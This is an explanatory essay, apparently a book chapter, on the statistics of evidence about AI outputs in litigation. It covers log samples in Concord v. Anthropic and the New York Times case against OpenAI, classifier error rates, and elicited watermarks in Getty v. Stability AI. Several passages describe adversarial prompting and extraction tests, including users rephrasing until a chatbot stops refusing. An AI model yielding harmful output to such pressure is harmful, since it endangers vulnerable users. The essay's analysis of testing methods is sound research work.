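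Anthropic also defended its sample against the objection that 1 million is a tiny fraction of the archive. It cited two cases, one in which a court accepted a sample of 5% of a population of 43,000 and another in which a court accepted 15% of 13,000. Both samples come to about 2,000. This is consistent with the statistics, because an archive's size hardly affects the margin of error once the archive is much larger than the sample. A sample of 1 million is about as informative for an archive of 500 million records as for one of 50 million.

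Each side's position on the sample was in tension with its position in the lawsuit. Anthropic described requests for lyrics as exceptionally rare, but rarer events need larger samples. The publishers alleged that countless users had asked for lyrics, and that millions of records contained the word "lyric". Anthropic pointed out that if they were right, its own sample was already more than adequate. If the archive held 500 million records and 2 million of them were requests for lyrics, a sample of 1 million would contain about 4,000 requests, and the margin of error would be 3%. But a record can contain the word "lyric" without being a request for one of the publishers' songs, so the search result didn't show how common such requests were.

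### Which days, and which users?

The formula assumes that every record in the archive has the same chance of selection. Anthropic proposed to draw its records at random from the whole six months. According to Chen, the publishers wanted theirs from a fixed set of days before and after they filed the lawsuit. Chen objected that people use Claude differently on weekdays and weekends, that the number of users was growing fast, and that the publishers' investigators might have been testing Claude around the filing date.

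If all the records come from ten days, one unusual day supplies about a tenth of the sample, even if the sample contains millions of records. The margin-of-error formula would then give a margin that is much too narrow, because it treats the records as millions of independent draws when in one important respect there are only ten. Investigators' test prompts are a particular problem when the event is rare. At a prevalence of 60 per million, a few dozen of these prompts in the sample could change the estimate substantially.

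The publishers had a better argument that a single assumed rate of 0.006% was too simple, because the sample had to cover several kinds of prompts and outputs, some much rarer than others. However, their example, Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for lyrics, was weak. If the archive held 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 5% chance of including that conversation. A party that wants a specific conversation should request it by name or date.

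The argument is much stronger for comparisons between groups, because a sample large enough to estimate the overall rate can be too small to show whether the rate changed when Anthropic was sued. The publishers sued on 18 October 2023, only 26 days into the six months. If Anthropic had spread 1 million records evenly over the period, about 142,000 would have come from before the lawsuit. At the assumed prevalence, these would include only eight or nine requests for lyrics, giving a margin of about 67%. Even with 5 million records spread evenly, the pre-lawsuit margin would be about 30%.

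The assumed prevalence was also for requests, but the publishers' case concerns Claude's answers. If one request in ten led Claude to reproduce a song, the 5 million records would contain about 30 such answers, with a margin of error of about 36%. A sample needs to be large enough to measure the rarest thing it will be used to count.

Anthropic produced a random sample of 5 million prompts and outputs, as the parties confirmed in their *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). This sample gives a more precise overall rate than Anthropic's original one, but the extra precision probably doesn't matter much. In an archive of 500 million records, a prevalence of 0.006% means 30,000 requests, give or take 7,600 with the original sample and 3,400 with the court's larger one. Few legal arguments would depend on that difference. The larger sample is more useful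 because it supplies five times as many examples to read.

### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

The largest published counts come from a lawsuit in New York, where *The New York Times* and other news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, which asks the judge to decide the case in OpenAI's favour without a trial. The company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of regurgitation (word-for-word reproduction of training text), or 1.2 per million conversations. The longest passages the brief mentions were 29 and 43 words.

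With only 24 matches, the square-root approximation is a little rough, so statisticians would use an exact interval. At the lower end of that interval, a sample of this size would contain 24 or more matches only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper end it would contain 24 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If each match was in a different conversation, the interval is about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. The true rate could therefore be 50% higher than OpenAI's figure or a third lower, but if it were one in 10,000, a sample of this size would be very unlikely to contain so few matches by chance alone.

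The interval corresponds to between about 770 and 1,790 conversations with a match per billion. The sampled conversations contained about 95 million outputs, or nearly five each. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day, which would be roughly 500 million conversations at the same ratio. At the sample's match rate, about 600 of those daily conversations would have reproduced some of the publishers' text, with a range of about 400 to 900. This projection is rough because the publishers had requested conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and the models have changed since then.

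The 95% level is a scientific convention, and civil courts apply a lower standard, the balance of probabilities. Suppose it mattered whether the true rate was above one in a million. The 95% interval includes rates above and below that, so a scientist might call the result inconclusive. But someone who had no particular view of the rate before learning of the 24 matches should put the probability that it is above one in a million at about 84%, which would meet the civil standard.

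### Why the experts' rates differ

OpenAI reports that the news publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. They were 0.00011% for *The Times* and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The highest rate is 55 times the lowest, but the experts were probably measuring different things. If each expert searched for a different client's articles, the larger archives should produce more matches. *The Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

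The denominators must differ too. Even one match in 20 million conversations would be a rate of 0.000005%, which is higher than the rate for The Intercept, so that expert must have divided by something larger, perhaps the number of outputs or a bigger set of logs.

A parallel lawsuit by book authors shows how much the choice of denominator can affect a reported rate. In its brief in that case (same date and title, 2026), OpenAI says its expert searched the 95 million outputs in the 20 million conversations and found 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim regurgitation. It gives the rate as 0.00007%, which is 14 divided by the number of conversations. Dividing by the number of outputs gives about 0.000015%, roughly a fifth as high. Both figures are correct, but a judge who compared one expert's rate per output with another's rate per conversation would see a difference that comes only from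 the denominators.

The authors' side found 31 instances in a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations, a rate of 0.00003%. If that set included all of the first 20 million, and both sides counted in the same way, the other 88 million conversations contained only 17 matches. That would be about a quarter of the rate in the first 20 million, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes an order for 88 million logs from before OpenAI added a filter against regurgitation. If these are the same logs, the lower rate is surprising, because the filter was not yet there to block matches. The two sides may have used different definitions of a match, or the sets may contain different kinds of conversations.

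These rates don't show how often ChatGPT reproduces text from an article when a user asks for it. They are calculated over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the news. OpenAI argues that people don't use ChatGPT to obtain old articles and that it trains its models to refuse such requests. Suppose only 200 of the 20 million conversations included a request for the text of an article, and all 24 matches came from those. The model would then have reproduced some text in 12% of them. If 20,000 conversations included such a request, the figure would be 0.12%. In the terms used earlier, the log sample measures *w* × *p*, so an expert also has to count the requests to find *p*. That count would also help to test OpenAI's claim that people don't use ChatGPT to obtain old articles.

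### The news publishers' answer

In a July 2026 motion, the news publishers argue that the 20 million conversations are not a fair sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They had first asked for 120 million. At 1.2 matches per million, that would have produced about 144 matches instead of 24 and reduced the relative margin of error from 40% to 16%. But their main complaint is about which conversations are missing, and a larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias from those omissions.

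According to the motion, OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations originally selected, partly because it had deleted them and partly because of processing errors. The publishers say that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question. That could matter a lot, because the model may then have the full text of a current article to copy from. They also say that, apart from one recently produced set, the 20 million are the only logs they received that include such conversations. The shortage might help explain the puzzling gap in the authors' case, although people are less likely to find a whole novel than a news article on the web.

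The replacements alone can't plausibly have made a common event look very rare. If matches were ten times as common in the 2 million missing conversations as in the other 18 million, a complete sample would have had about 46 matches instead of 24, or 2.3 per million. For the rate to reach one in 10,000, a complete sample would have needed 2,000 matches, nearly all of them in the missing tenth.

The effect of earlier deletions is harder to bound. The publishers say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations that users had erased or had chosen not to save, so these could never have entered the sample. People who copy paywalled articles might or might not be especially likely to use such settings. The 20 million conversations can't settle this, because they all come from the logs that survived. They also come only from the consumer version of ChatGPT, so they aren't direct evidence about businesses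 that use OpenAI's models in their own software.

The news publishers also make an argument that doesn't depend on the rate. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they argued in October 2026 that OpenAI copied their articles whole to train its models and to answer questions, and that this was not fair use (the American rule that permits some copying without permission). If copying during training is itself unlawful, a low rate of regurgitation is not a complete defence, though it may still matter to the argument about harm to the publishers' market. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 in 20 million in a brief filed the same day.

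The judge had not ruled on summary judgment by 2 November, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The rates are so far one side's evidence, and no court has decided how much they prove.

### What if the search finds nothing?

A search that finds no harmful outputs can still put an upper limit on their rate. If each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing a harmful output, the chance that *n* conversations contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives very nearly 3/*n*. After *n* conversations without a harmful output, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

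According to OpenAI's brief in the news case, its expert searched logs of real conversations and also tested the models with prompts about 710 randomly selected articles. The log search found 24 cases of regurgitation in 20 million, or 1.2 per million. The test found none in more than 68,000 outputs, but this is much weaker evidence of a low rate. If the outputs were independent trials, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 44 per million, which is 37 times the rate found in the logs. At a true rate of 1.2 per million, a test of this size would find nothing about 92% of the time.

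The trials weren't independent, either. The expert obtained roughly 96 outputs for each article, and a model that hasn't memorised an article will fail to reproduce it in any of them. An estimate of how many articles the model might reproduce in response to such prompts therefore rests on closer to 710 trials. The upper limit is then about 0.4% of articles, which would be about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works that the news publishers are suing over. The actual number may be far lower, but this test can't establish that.

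The rule also assumes that the search would have recognised a harmful output. A search for identical strings of words will miss a close paraphrase, and it can miss a copied sentence if someone has removed a name from the middle. This matters in the New York case, where the publishers say OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations contained 19 billion redactions. OpenAI later produced a version with fewer.

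### When most of the flags are wrong

Word-for-word copying is fairly easy to find because a computer can compare each output with the original. A harmful answer about suicide has no original to compare it with, so a company that wants to check millions of conversations needs a classifier, a program that flags the ones that seem to contain a harmful answer. A classifier's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the percentage of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity, the percentage of other conversations that it does not flag.

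OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, 1,500 out of a million users would show the signs, and a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would flag 1,350 of them. (OpenAI's own methods may be better or worse.) It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags, about 12%, would be correct.

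Anyone who reported the share of flagged users as the prevalence would put it at 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. With known error rates, one can correct for this:

true prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, so here it is 1%. The formula then gives back 0.15%. But when the event is rare, a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. If the specificity is really 98.9%, the same number of flags implies a prevalence of about 0.04%, and if it is 99.1%, about 0.26%. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 conversations that contain no signs of suicidal planning.

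For rarer events, the same classifier is nearly useless on its own. At 1.2 cases per million, it would produce more than 9,000 false flags for every correct one. A search for identical text can find events this rare because two long passages almost never match by accident. If a classifier for harmful advice were used to report a rate of one in 10,000, false flags could easily account for the whole rate.

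The usual remedy is for people to read what the classifier flags. In the example, they would read 11,335 users' conversations instead of a million, and would still see 90% of the real cases. They would also have to check some of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the classifier missed. If they read 3,000 of those and found nothing, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.1%, by the rule of three. Among about 989,000 unflagged users, that could mean nearly 1,000 missed cases, compared with 1,350 found. The true number in the example is only 150, but establishing that would take a much larger check.

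A court also needs to know what the classifier was built to find. OpenAI's 0.15% measures users' distress, so a claimant would be wrong to cite it as a rate of harmful outputs. In the formula for the deployment rate, it is closer to *w*, the share of people in a situation where a bad answer would be dangerous. Someone still has to estimate *p*, the probability that the answer is bad. If ChatGPT gave harmful answers to one in 1,000 of these users in a given week, 1.5 of every million users would be affected. A random sample of 5 million users would then include only seven or eight of them.

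It is much more efficient to let a classifier pick out distressed users and have people check the answers they received. But the cases the classifier misses may not be typical. When someone hints at suicide without mentioning it directly, both the classifier and the chatbot are more likely to miss the danger. The chatbot may then give a harmful answer in a conversation that the classifier doesn't flag, so an estimate based only on flagged users could be too low.

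## What does an output prove if someone set out to obtain it?

The conversations in a log sample are ones that people had for their own reasons. Much of the evidence in lawsuits against AI companies instead consists of elicited outputs, which a lawyer, an expert or the claimant obtained by trying to make the model misbehave. An elicited output proves that the model can produce it, but the person who obtained it chose the prompt and may have tried thousands of others first. Defendants usually reply that no ordinary user would have typed that prompt. The English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* contains the most detailed judicial examination of that reply so far.

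### One watermark per version

Getty Images licenses photographs. Every picture on its websites carries a grey watermark with the name Getty Images or iStock (a Getty company), and paying customers receive a copy without it. Stability AI offers Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. The model's training data included watermarked Getty pictures, and some versions occasionally add a Getty watermark, often distorted, to the images they generate. Getty sued for trade mark infringement, among other claims.

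In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court, 2025), both sides accepted that Getty had to prove its case separately for each version of Stability's model, because the versions had different training data and filters. For each version, Getty had to show that it was more likely than not that the model had produced, in the UK, at least one image with a Getty watermark and at least one with an iStock watermark.

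Stability argued that Getty had not proved that a single UK user had ever seen a watermark. Its barrister confirmed that it would not argue that the watermarks were too few to matter, a defence called *de minimis*. The rate therefore mattered only if it was practically zero. If UK users made 10 million images with one version of the model, a chance of about one in 14 million per image would be enough to make at least one watermark more likely than not. Neither side ran a test that could detect a rate that low.

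### The four kinds of prompt

Getty's expert, Professor Farid, and its solicitors tried to obtain watermarks from seven versions of the model. They used captions copied word for word from Getty's websites and ChatGPT's rewordings of those captions. Ms Varty, a witness for Getty, made up captions in a similar style about real or imaginary events. She also wrote short prompts containing either "news photo" or "vector art", phrases she understood might produce watermarks. Getty relied on 95 watermarked images that the five older versions produced from these prompts. The two newest versions, SD XL and v1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts.

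Farid and Stability's expert, Professor Brox, largely agreed about what such tests can show. Brox called the tests an "adversarial attack", but said this wasn't a criticism and that they were valid as "a proof of existence". Both experts thought the tests probably overstated how common watermarks were, because a Getty caption is especially likely to steer the model towards what it learned from Getty pictures. Farid said he would have needed many more images per prompt and a huge range of users' prompts to work out a probability.

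The two sides also agreed that an elicited watermark helped Getty's legal case only if the prompt was representative of what real users type. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, therefore went through the kinds of prompt one by one.

### Why two short phrases counted and the captions did not

The copied captions were long. One, about a state visit to the White House, had 63 words. Getty argued that people might paste in such a caption to get a similar picture without paying for it. Its evidence was that 690 of 470,000 prompts from its own image generator, or about 15 in 10,000, shared at least five words with a Getty caption. Stability responded with 10,000 prompts that real users had given SD XL and v1.6 on three days in March and April 2025. Only one of these shared at least five words with a caption, and it was a phrase anybody might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert".

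About 8 in 10,000 prompts on Getty's generator matched a caption for ten words or more, while none in Stability's sample did. If Stable Diffusion's users had pasted captions as often as Getty's customers did, a sample of that size would have had only about a 0.03% chance of containing none. The judge therefore had good reason to find that the two groups behave differently. The sample doesn't rule out that some Stable Diffusion users have pasted in captions, because by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Getty objected that the sample was too small, but it had agreed to the size beforehand and had the burden of proof.

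The judge found no evidence that anyone outside the lawsuit had obtained a watermark by pasting in a caption. She rejected the reworded captions for the same reason, since a user would have to find a caption and then also reword it. Ms Varty's made-up captions followed Getty's house style, including a date format that is unusual in Britain, and the judge saw no reason to think that users would imitate that style.

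The two short phrases were different because real people had used them. In August 2022, a user complained online that a "vector art" prompt had put the iStock watermark all over the images. The following month, Stability's chief executive received a message warning that prompts with this phrase produced the watermark "very frequently". The evidence for "news photo" was weaker. Somebody had used the phrase to make a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and it came out with a Getty watermark, but the picture was made with v1.5, a version that wasn't part of the case. Farid added that users of image generators often reuse stock phrases that give them the look they want.

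The judge inferred from this evidence, and from the watermarks the same phrases had produced in Getty's tests, that at least one UK user of several older versions had typed the phrases and got a watermark. She had no evidence that any of the users who complained were in Britain, but nobody had suggested that the model worked differently there. She made no finding about how likely a watermark was, and said that neither side's experiments allowed one.

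One picture from another version was enough for "news photo", but 690 prompts from another generator were not enough for captions. The best justification for this apparent inconsistency is that Getty's customers know its captions, and that Stability had direct evidence about its own users. The parties could still have replaced some of this inference with counting. The judge noted that Getty had not analysed how often people write "news photo". Stability took the prompts for one of its tests from a collection of 2 million images and prompts from the early versions, and searching it would have given a fair estimate of how common "news photo" and the captions were.

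| Versions | Watermarked images from Getty's main tests | Evidence from real users | Proved for at least one UK user |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2, v1.3, v1.4 | 57 | Posts and complaints; Stability conceded a "non-trivial" incidence | Getty and iStock watermarks |
| v2.0, v2.1 | 38 | Posts and complaints; Stability conceded "some instances" | Getty watermarks only |
| SD XL, v1.6 | None in 2,600 attempts | None after release | Neither |

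### When a test finds nothing

In its own tests, Stability put 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts into each of four versions of the model (v1.4, v1.6, v2.1 and SD XL), with 4,000 requests per version, and got no watermarks. But the judge found that v1.4 and v2.1 had both given real users watermarks, so the test couldn't distinguish a version with the problem from one without it. Both experts thought the prompts leaned towards artists' use of the model. Brox accepted that the result probably understated how common watermarks were, and the judge gave it very little weight.

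Getty's failure to obtain watermarks from SD XL and v1.6 is more informative. Its tests favoured watermarks, and the people running them wanted to find some. If such prompts produced none in 2,600 attempts, ordinary prompts were probably producing very few. An elicited output is weak evidence that ordinary users often get it, but a determined search that fails can be good evidence that they don't. The strength of that evidence depends partly on who was searching, since an expert for the defence has less reason to persist.

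In separate experiments for another part of the case, Getty got one watermarked image from SD XL and three from v1.6. These images didn't help Getty, because it had used copied or reworded captions as prompts, and one of the v1.6 prompts also contained its name. The judge also relied on evidence that Stability's staff had discussed removing watermarked pictures from the training data before they released SD XL, and that users had posted on Reddit about watermarks from the older versions, while Getty found no such posts about the newer ones. Getty answered that people throw away a spoiled image without telling anyone. Most surely do, but that was equally true with the older versions, and some people had complained about those.

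Getty might have settled the question by sampling the images that users had made on Stability's DreamStudio service. Stability held over 243 million of them. Its lawyers said that transferring them all would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not press for them. The judge pointed out that Getty could have looked at a sample. If more than 3 in every million images from the newer versions had a watermark, a check of 1 million would very probably have found one.

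Proving that somebody had seen a watermark was also not enough, because a badly distorted one doesn't infringe a trade mark. According to the law firm CMS, Getty won only on isolated, historic watermarks, namely iStock ones and Getty ones from v2.1. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on a separate copyright claim, but Popple and Acton (2026) report that she refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings.

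### Prompting studies in the OpenAI case

In the news publishers' lawsuit in New York, experts for both sides tried to make OpenAI's models reproduce articles. In its brief, OpenAI presents figures from these attempts as proof that regurgitation is extremely rare.

| Study | Size | Articles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about articles | Over 68,000 outputs | 710, chosen at random | No regurgitation |
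| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | Over 9,400 prompts | 19, one from each outlet | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | These publishers' articles | Parts of under 2.6% of articles; on average under 4.4% of the text of each |

The first result is compatible with the 24 matches in 20 million conversations, since at that rate a test of 68,000 outputs would usually find nothing. But every prompt was about one of the publishers' articles, unlike nearly all ordinary conversations, so one might still have expected a few matches. Perhaps the matches in the logs came from a few articles that many websites had copied. A random sample of 710 out of 10.8 million would almost certainly miss them.

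A study supports that explanation. The publishers' original complaint came with an exhibit of 100 articles that ChatGPT had allegedly memorised. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, Freeman, Rippe and colleagues tested 99 of these in 2024, along with 100 arbitrary older *Times* articles and 90 published after the models' training ended. In three tests on GPT-4, the longest exact match averaged 56 to 70 characters for the articles in the complaint, 31 to 33 for the arbitrary ones and 27 to 29 for the new ones.

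The new articles serve as a control because GPT-4 could not have memorised them. Their matches of 27 to 29 characters, or about five words, are roughly what common phrases and lucky guesses produce. Matches for the arbitrary articles were barely longer, while those for the articles in the complaint were about twice as long. Whoever chose the exhibit had therefore picked articles that GPT-4 had memorised unusually well. That is not improper in a complaint, but those 100 articles are not a sound basis for estimating what the model would do with the millions of others.

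Freeman and colleagues also could not reproduce the complaint's strongest results, near-exact matches of about 2,000 characters. They suggest that the models may have changed, that the complaint may have left out part of the method, or that the *Times* may have used a different temperature setting. OpenAI has also been trying to find out how the results were obtained. In March 2026, it asked the judge to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

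OpenAI's adversarial study is hard to interpret because it covered only 19 articles. The average of 2.3% could mean that the model reproduced a sentence from each article, or that it reproduced about 44% of one and nothing of the rest. The publishers' experts got partial matches from under 2.6% of articles. If the true share of susceptible articles is close to that, a random sample of 19 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The study also took one article from each outlet, so only one came from *The Times*, which owns more than half of the articles in the lawsuit.

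The total number of prompts can mislead too, because a very large study may still try each article relatively few times. OpenAI calls the publishers' 250 million prompts "extreme attempts", and the publishers' experts also used non-public models and special settings that a ChatGPT user doesn't have. But if the prompts covered most of the 10.8 million articles, each article got only about 23, while OpenAI's own expert used nearly 500 per article. A more persistent search might therefore reach well over 2.6% of the articles. Even 2.6% of the roughly 6 million articles from *The Times* would be 156,000.

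None of this means that regurgitation is common in ordinary use. OpenAI also compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in *Authors Guild v. Google*, an earlier case in which the court held that Google's display of short snippets from books was fair use. The comparison is fair for the amount of text, but Google showed snippets deliberately and designed its system to limit them, while OpenAI says that its models aren't supposed to show such text at all.

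How much the prompting studies matter depends on what the court uses them for. If the issue is whether people read ChatGPT's answers instead of buying newspapers, then prompts that no reader would write are nearly irrelevant. In a brief supporting neither side, the law professor Matthew Sag argues that the court should judge outputs "under realistic conditions" when it decides whether the training was transformative, meaning that it put the articles to a new kind of use (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). The logs of 20 million conversations would then be the better evidence, but the New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on them. If the court grants the motion, the prompting studies will matter more.

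### Fifty words in California, song lyrics in Munich

Two other copyright cases were easier because the evidence from prompting was clear. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), book authors sued Meta in California for training its Llama models on their books. Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words from any of the books, even under adversarial prompting, and the judge found the training to be fair use. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), a German music rights society sued in Munich over song lyrics. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, and the court held OpenAI, rather than the person who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs.

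In *Kadrey*, even people who tried hard got little, so ordinary users were unlikely to get more. OpenAI could not plausibly blame the prompt in *GEMA*, because people got the lyrics with hardly any effort. The *Times* exhibit is harder to assess because the publishers may have worked hard to obtain its long passages. OpenAI's test of 710 articles is also harder to assess, since OpenAI found nothing but may not have searched very hard.

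The difference between books and lyrics probably has a technical explanation as well. In the Getty case, both experts thought models memorise mainly text that appears many times in their training data. Popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, while a complete novel usually appears on far fewer. We can therefore infer little from either judgment about how a model would handle other kinds of text. The 50-word limit also applies only to the methods the experts tried, and a better method might obtain more.

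### Is the person who wrote the prompt responsible for the result?

OpenAI first responded publicly to *The Times* in January 2024, saying that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or had "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", and that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point with a joke. If you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into letters, you can find any message in it, including today's lead article in *The Times*, so by the newspaper's logic it should sue the toothpick company.

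Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, quote both statements and reject the idea behind them that a model is a neutral tool and any copying happens when somebody types a prompt. They define a training text as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be reconstructed from the model. On this definition, memorisation happens during training and a prompt only reveals it. The model could with some probability produce the same text for a user who did not want to copy anything. They also point out that the developer can train the model differently or block the output, and they take no position on who should win the lawsuits.

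The toothpick analogy fails because all the information in the toothpick case comes from the person measuring. To find a given article in the toothpick's length, that person would have to specify the point of measurement in about as much detail as the article contains. A one-sentence prompt that produces several hundred words of an article can't have supplied those words. The analogy becomes fairer as the prompt gets longer and the output shorter. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, the prompts in the complaint ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs, so the analogy may fit some of the examples and not others.

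Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, defend a more careful version of OpenAI's argument. They accept that a model encodes information about its training data, but deny that a successful extraction proves the model contains a copy in the legal sense, because the user started the process, chose a specific prompt and often supplied part of the answer. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with special tools and prior knowledge of what was on it. American courts have also distinguished a machine from its operator. In a case about a remote recording service, the court held that the subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button.

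The two papers disagree less about the facts than it seems. Both would accept that a long, near-exact passage from a short prompt shows that the text influenced the model in great detail. They disagree about whether the law should call this a copy and who should be responsible for it, and further tests would not resolve those copyright questions. The prompt did cause the output, but this proves little as evidence, because the same prompt would not have produced the passage from a model that had not been trained on the article.

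Haviv and colleagues also use Getty as an example, writing that the claimants obtained the watermark by copying the exact grammar and structure of Getty's captions. That is true of most of the prompts, but the judge had already rejected those prompts, and Getty won on the two short phrases.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini cautions that extraction tests do not reflect average use, and that they give a lower limit for what a model has memorised, since a better method might find more. In the Getty case, the experts thought that elicited outputs probably overstated what ordinary users see. The same test can therefore understate how much a model has memorised and overstate how often that material appears in ordinary use. A claimant trying to prove memorisation and a defendant disputing how often the material appears may both be right to cite it.

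The other common reply is that some real users also try to get bad outputs. In the formula for the deployment rate, an adversarial prompt has a negligible *w* only if nobody outside the lawsuit has a reason to write one. Getty made this argument when it said people would paste in captions to avoid paying, and it lost because it couldn't point to anyone who had. The argument is much easier to make about instructions for a weapon or sexual images of a real person, because some people badly want these things and may just try again after a refusal. One success may be enough to cause serious harm, so an expert who imitates such users is running a realistic test. The tester should still have about the same skill, time and access as those users. An output that takes a team of experts, a non-public model and millions of prompts shows little about what a teenager could get on a phone.

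### Users who brought it on themselves

A possible compromise is to let users sue over a harmful output only if they didn't induce it. Stability argued similarly in the Getty case that Getty had consented to every image its own agents produced for the lawsuit, so those images couldn't be infringements. By the end of the trial, the parties hardly disagreed about this, and Stability accepted that the images were still relevant to what real users might have seen. An elicited output can therefore be good evidence of wrongs done to other people, even if the person who elicited it can't sue over the output itself.

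This rule seems right for a claimant who gets a chatbot to write lies about him so that he can sue. If he shows them to nobody, he has little to complain about. But the rule works badly if "induce" covers everyone who pressed the chatbot for an answer. A person in a suicidal crisis may keep rephrasing a question until the chatbot stops refusing. That person induced the answer in the ordinary sense, but is also the kind of user the refusal was meant to protect. A better rule might depend on whether the user wanted the harmful result and was in a fit state to choose it, although that is much harder to prove than the wording of a prompt.

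The rule also does not settle claims by third parties. If a user gets a model to produce a defamatory story and posts it, the person in the story had no part in the prompting. The user's conduct may reduce the company's share of the blame, but it is not a reason to reject the victim's claim.

### How much weight should an elicited output get?

The Getty judgment suggests first checking whether the prompt is realistic. An expert's opinion that a prompt looks natural is much weaker evidence than records of people using it. Farid wrote in his report that typing in captions was not an unusual way to use an image generator, but under cross-examination he accepted that he had probably found no example of a caption copied word for word. An operator with logs can count how many users wrote something similar. Without logs, public posts can show that a kind of prompt exists but not how common it is,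 since people post the outputs that surprise them.

The number of attempts the tester made also matters. If a claimant exhibits one harmful answer from three runs of one prompt, a 95% interval for the probability of that answer is about 1% to 91%, which is almost no information. If the one answer came from 10,000 runs, the interval is about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

When a tester has searched through many different prompts, a single harmful answer is weak evidence about the prompt that produced it, because the tester chose that prompt for having worked. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tester runs them once each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce it. That prompt will look special even though it is no worse than the others. Running it again, say 1,000 times, and leaving the original success out of the count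 corrects for this. If the harmful answer hardly ever recurs, the original result was a fluke. If it recurs half the time, the prompt does cause the behaviour, and the remaining question is whether anyone else would write it.

The amount of information in the prompt matters most when the output is a copy. Suppose a model has never seen an article, but the prompt contains enough of it for the model to guess each next word correctly nine times out of ten. The model would get the next ten words right about 35% of the time, the next 50 about once in 200 attempts, and the next 300 about twice in 100 trillion attempts. A short match after a long prompt may therefore be a good guess, but a long match can't realistically be one. Nine in ten is a generous assumption for most prose, though not for a famous quotation or a standard legal notice.

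A control test makes this less dependent on assumptions. The tester can use the same method on texts the model can't have seen, as Freeman and colleagues did with new articles, and count only what exceeds that baseline. Haviv and colleagues recommend similar checks of whether the resemblance persists across diverse prompts and whether the model would have produced something similar without access to the original. For harmful advice, a comparable check is whether the prompt already contained the dangerous information. A chatbot that repeats a dose the user typed makes a different mistake from one that suggests the dose itself.

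## How can a probability too small to observe be estimated?

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in a million samples, a tester who runs that prompt 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Researchers still publish probabilities of one in a million, and some far smaller. These figures include exact calculations, estimates with a known error, and forecasts that depend on an assumption nobody has tested at that scale, but they can all look the same in an expert's report.

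### Repeating the prompt

If each sample independently has probability *p* of producing an output, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.001, this comes to 63% for 1,000 samples. Solving for *n* gives the number of samples needed for a chance *c* of at least one success:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

A tester would need about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output at least once. Even then, the tester will probably have seen it only a few times, too few to measure the rate. Estimating the rate with a 25% margin of error takes about 61 examples of the output, as with the log samples in *Concord*, so the tester would need about 61 million samples of one prompt. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request, and ten harmful ones among them would give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000 for the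 rate.

The formula also assumes that the attempts don't influence one another. But they may well do so if a user keeps asking in the same conversation, because the model generates each answer from a text that includes the earlier ones. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, do without this assumption. They train a program to predict how many answers it takes to reach the first unsafe one, then correct its predictions against prompts they have sampled. For each new prompt, the method gives a lower limit on that number, and the limits are guaranteed to hold for, for example, about 90% of prompts.

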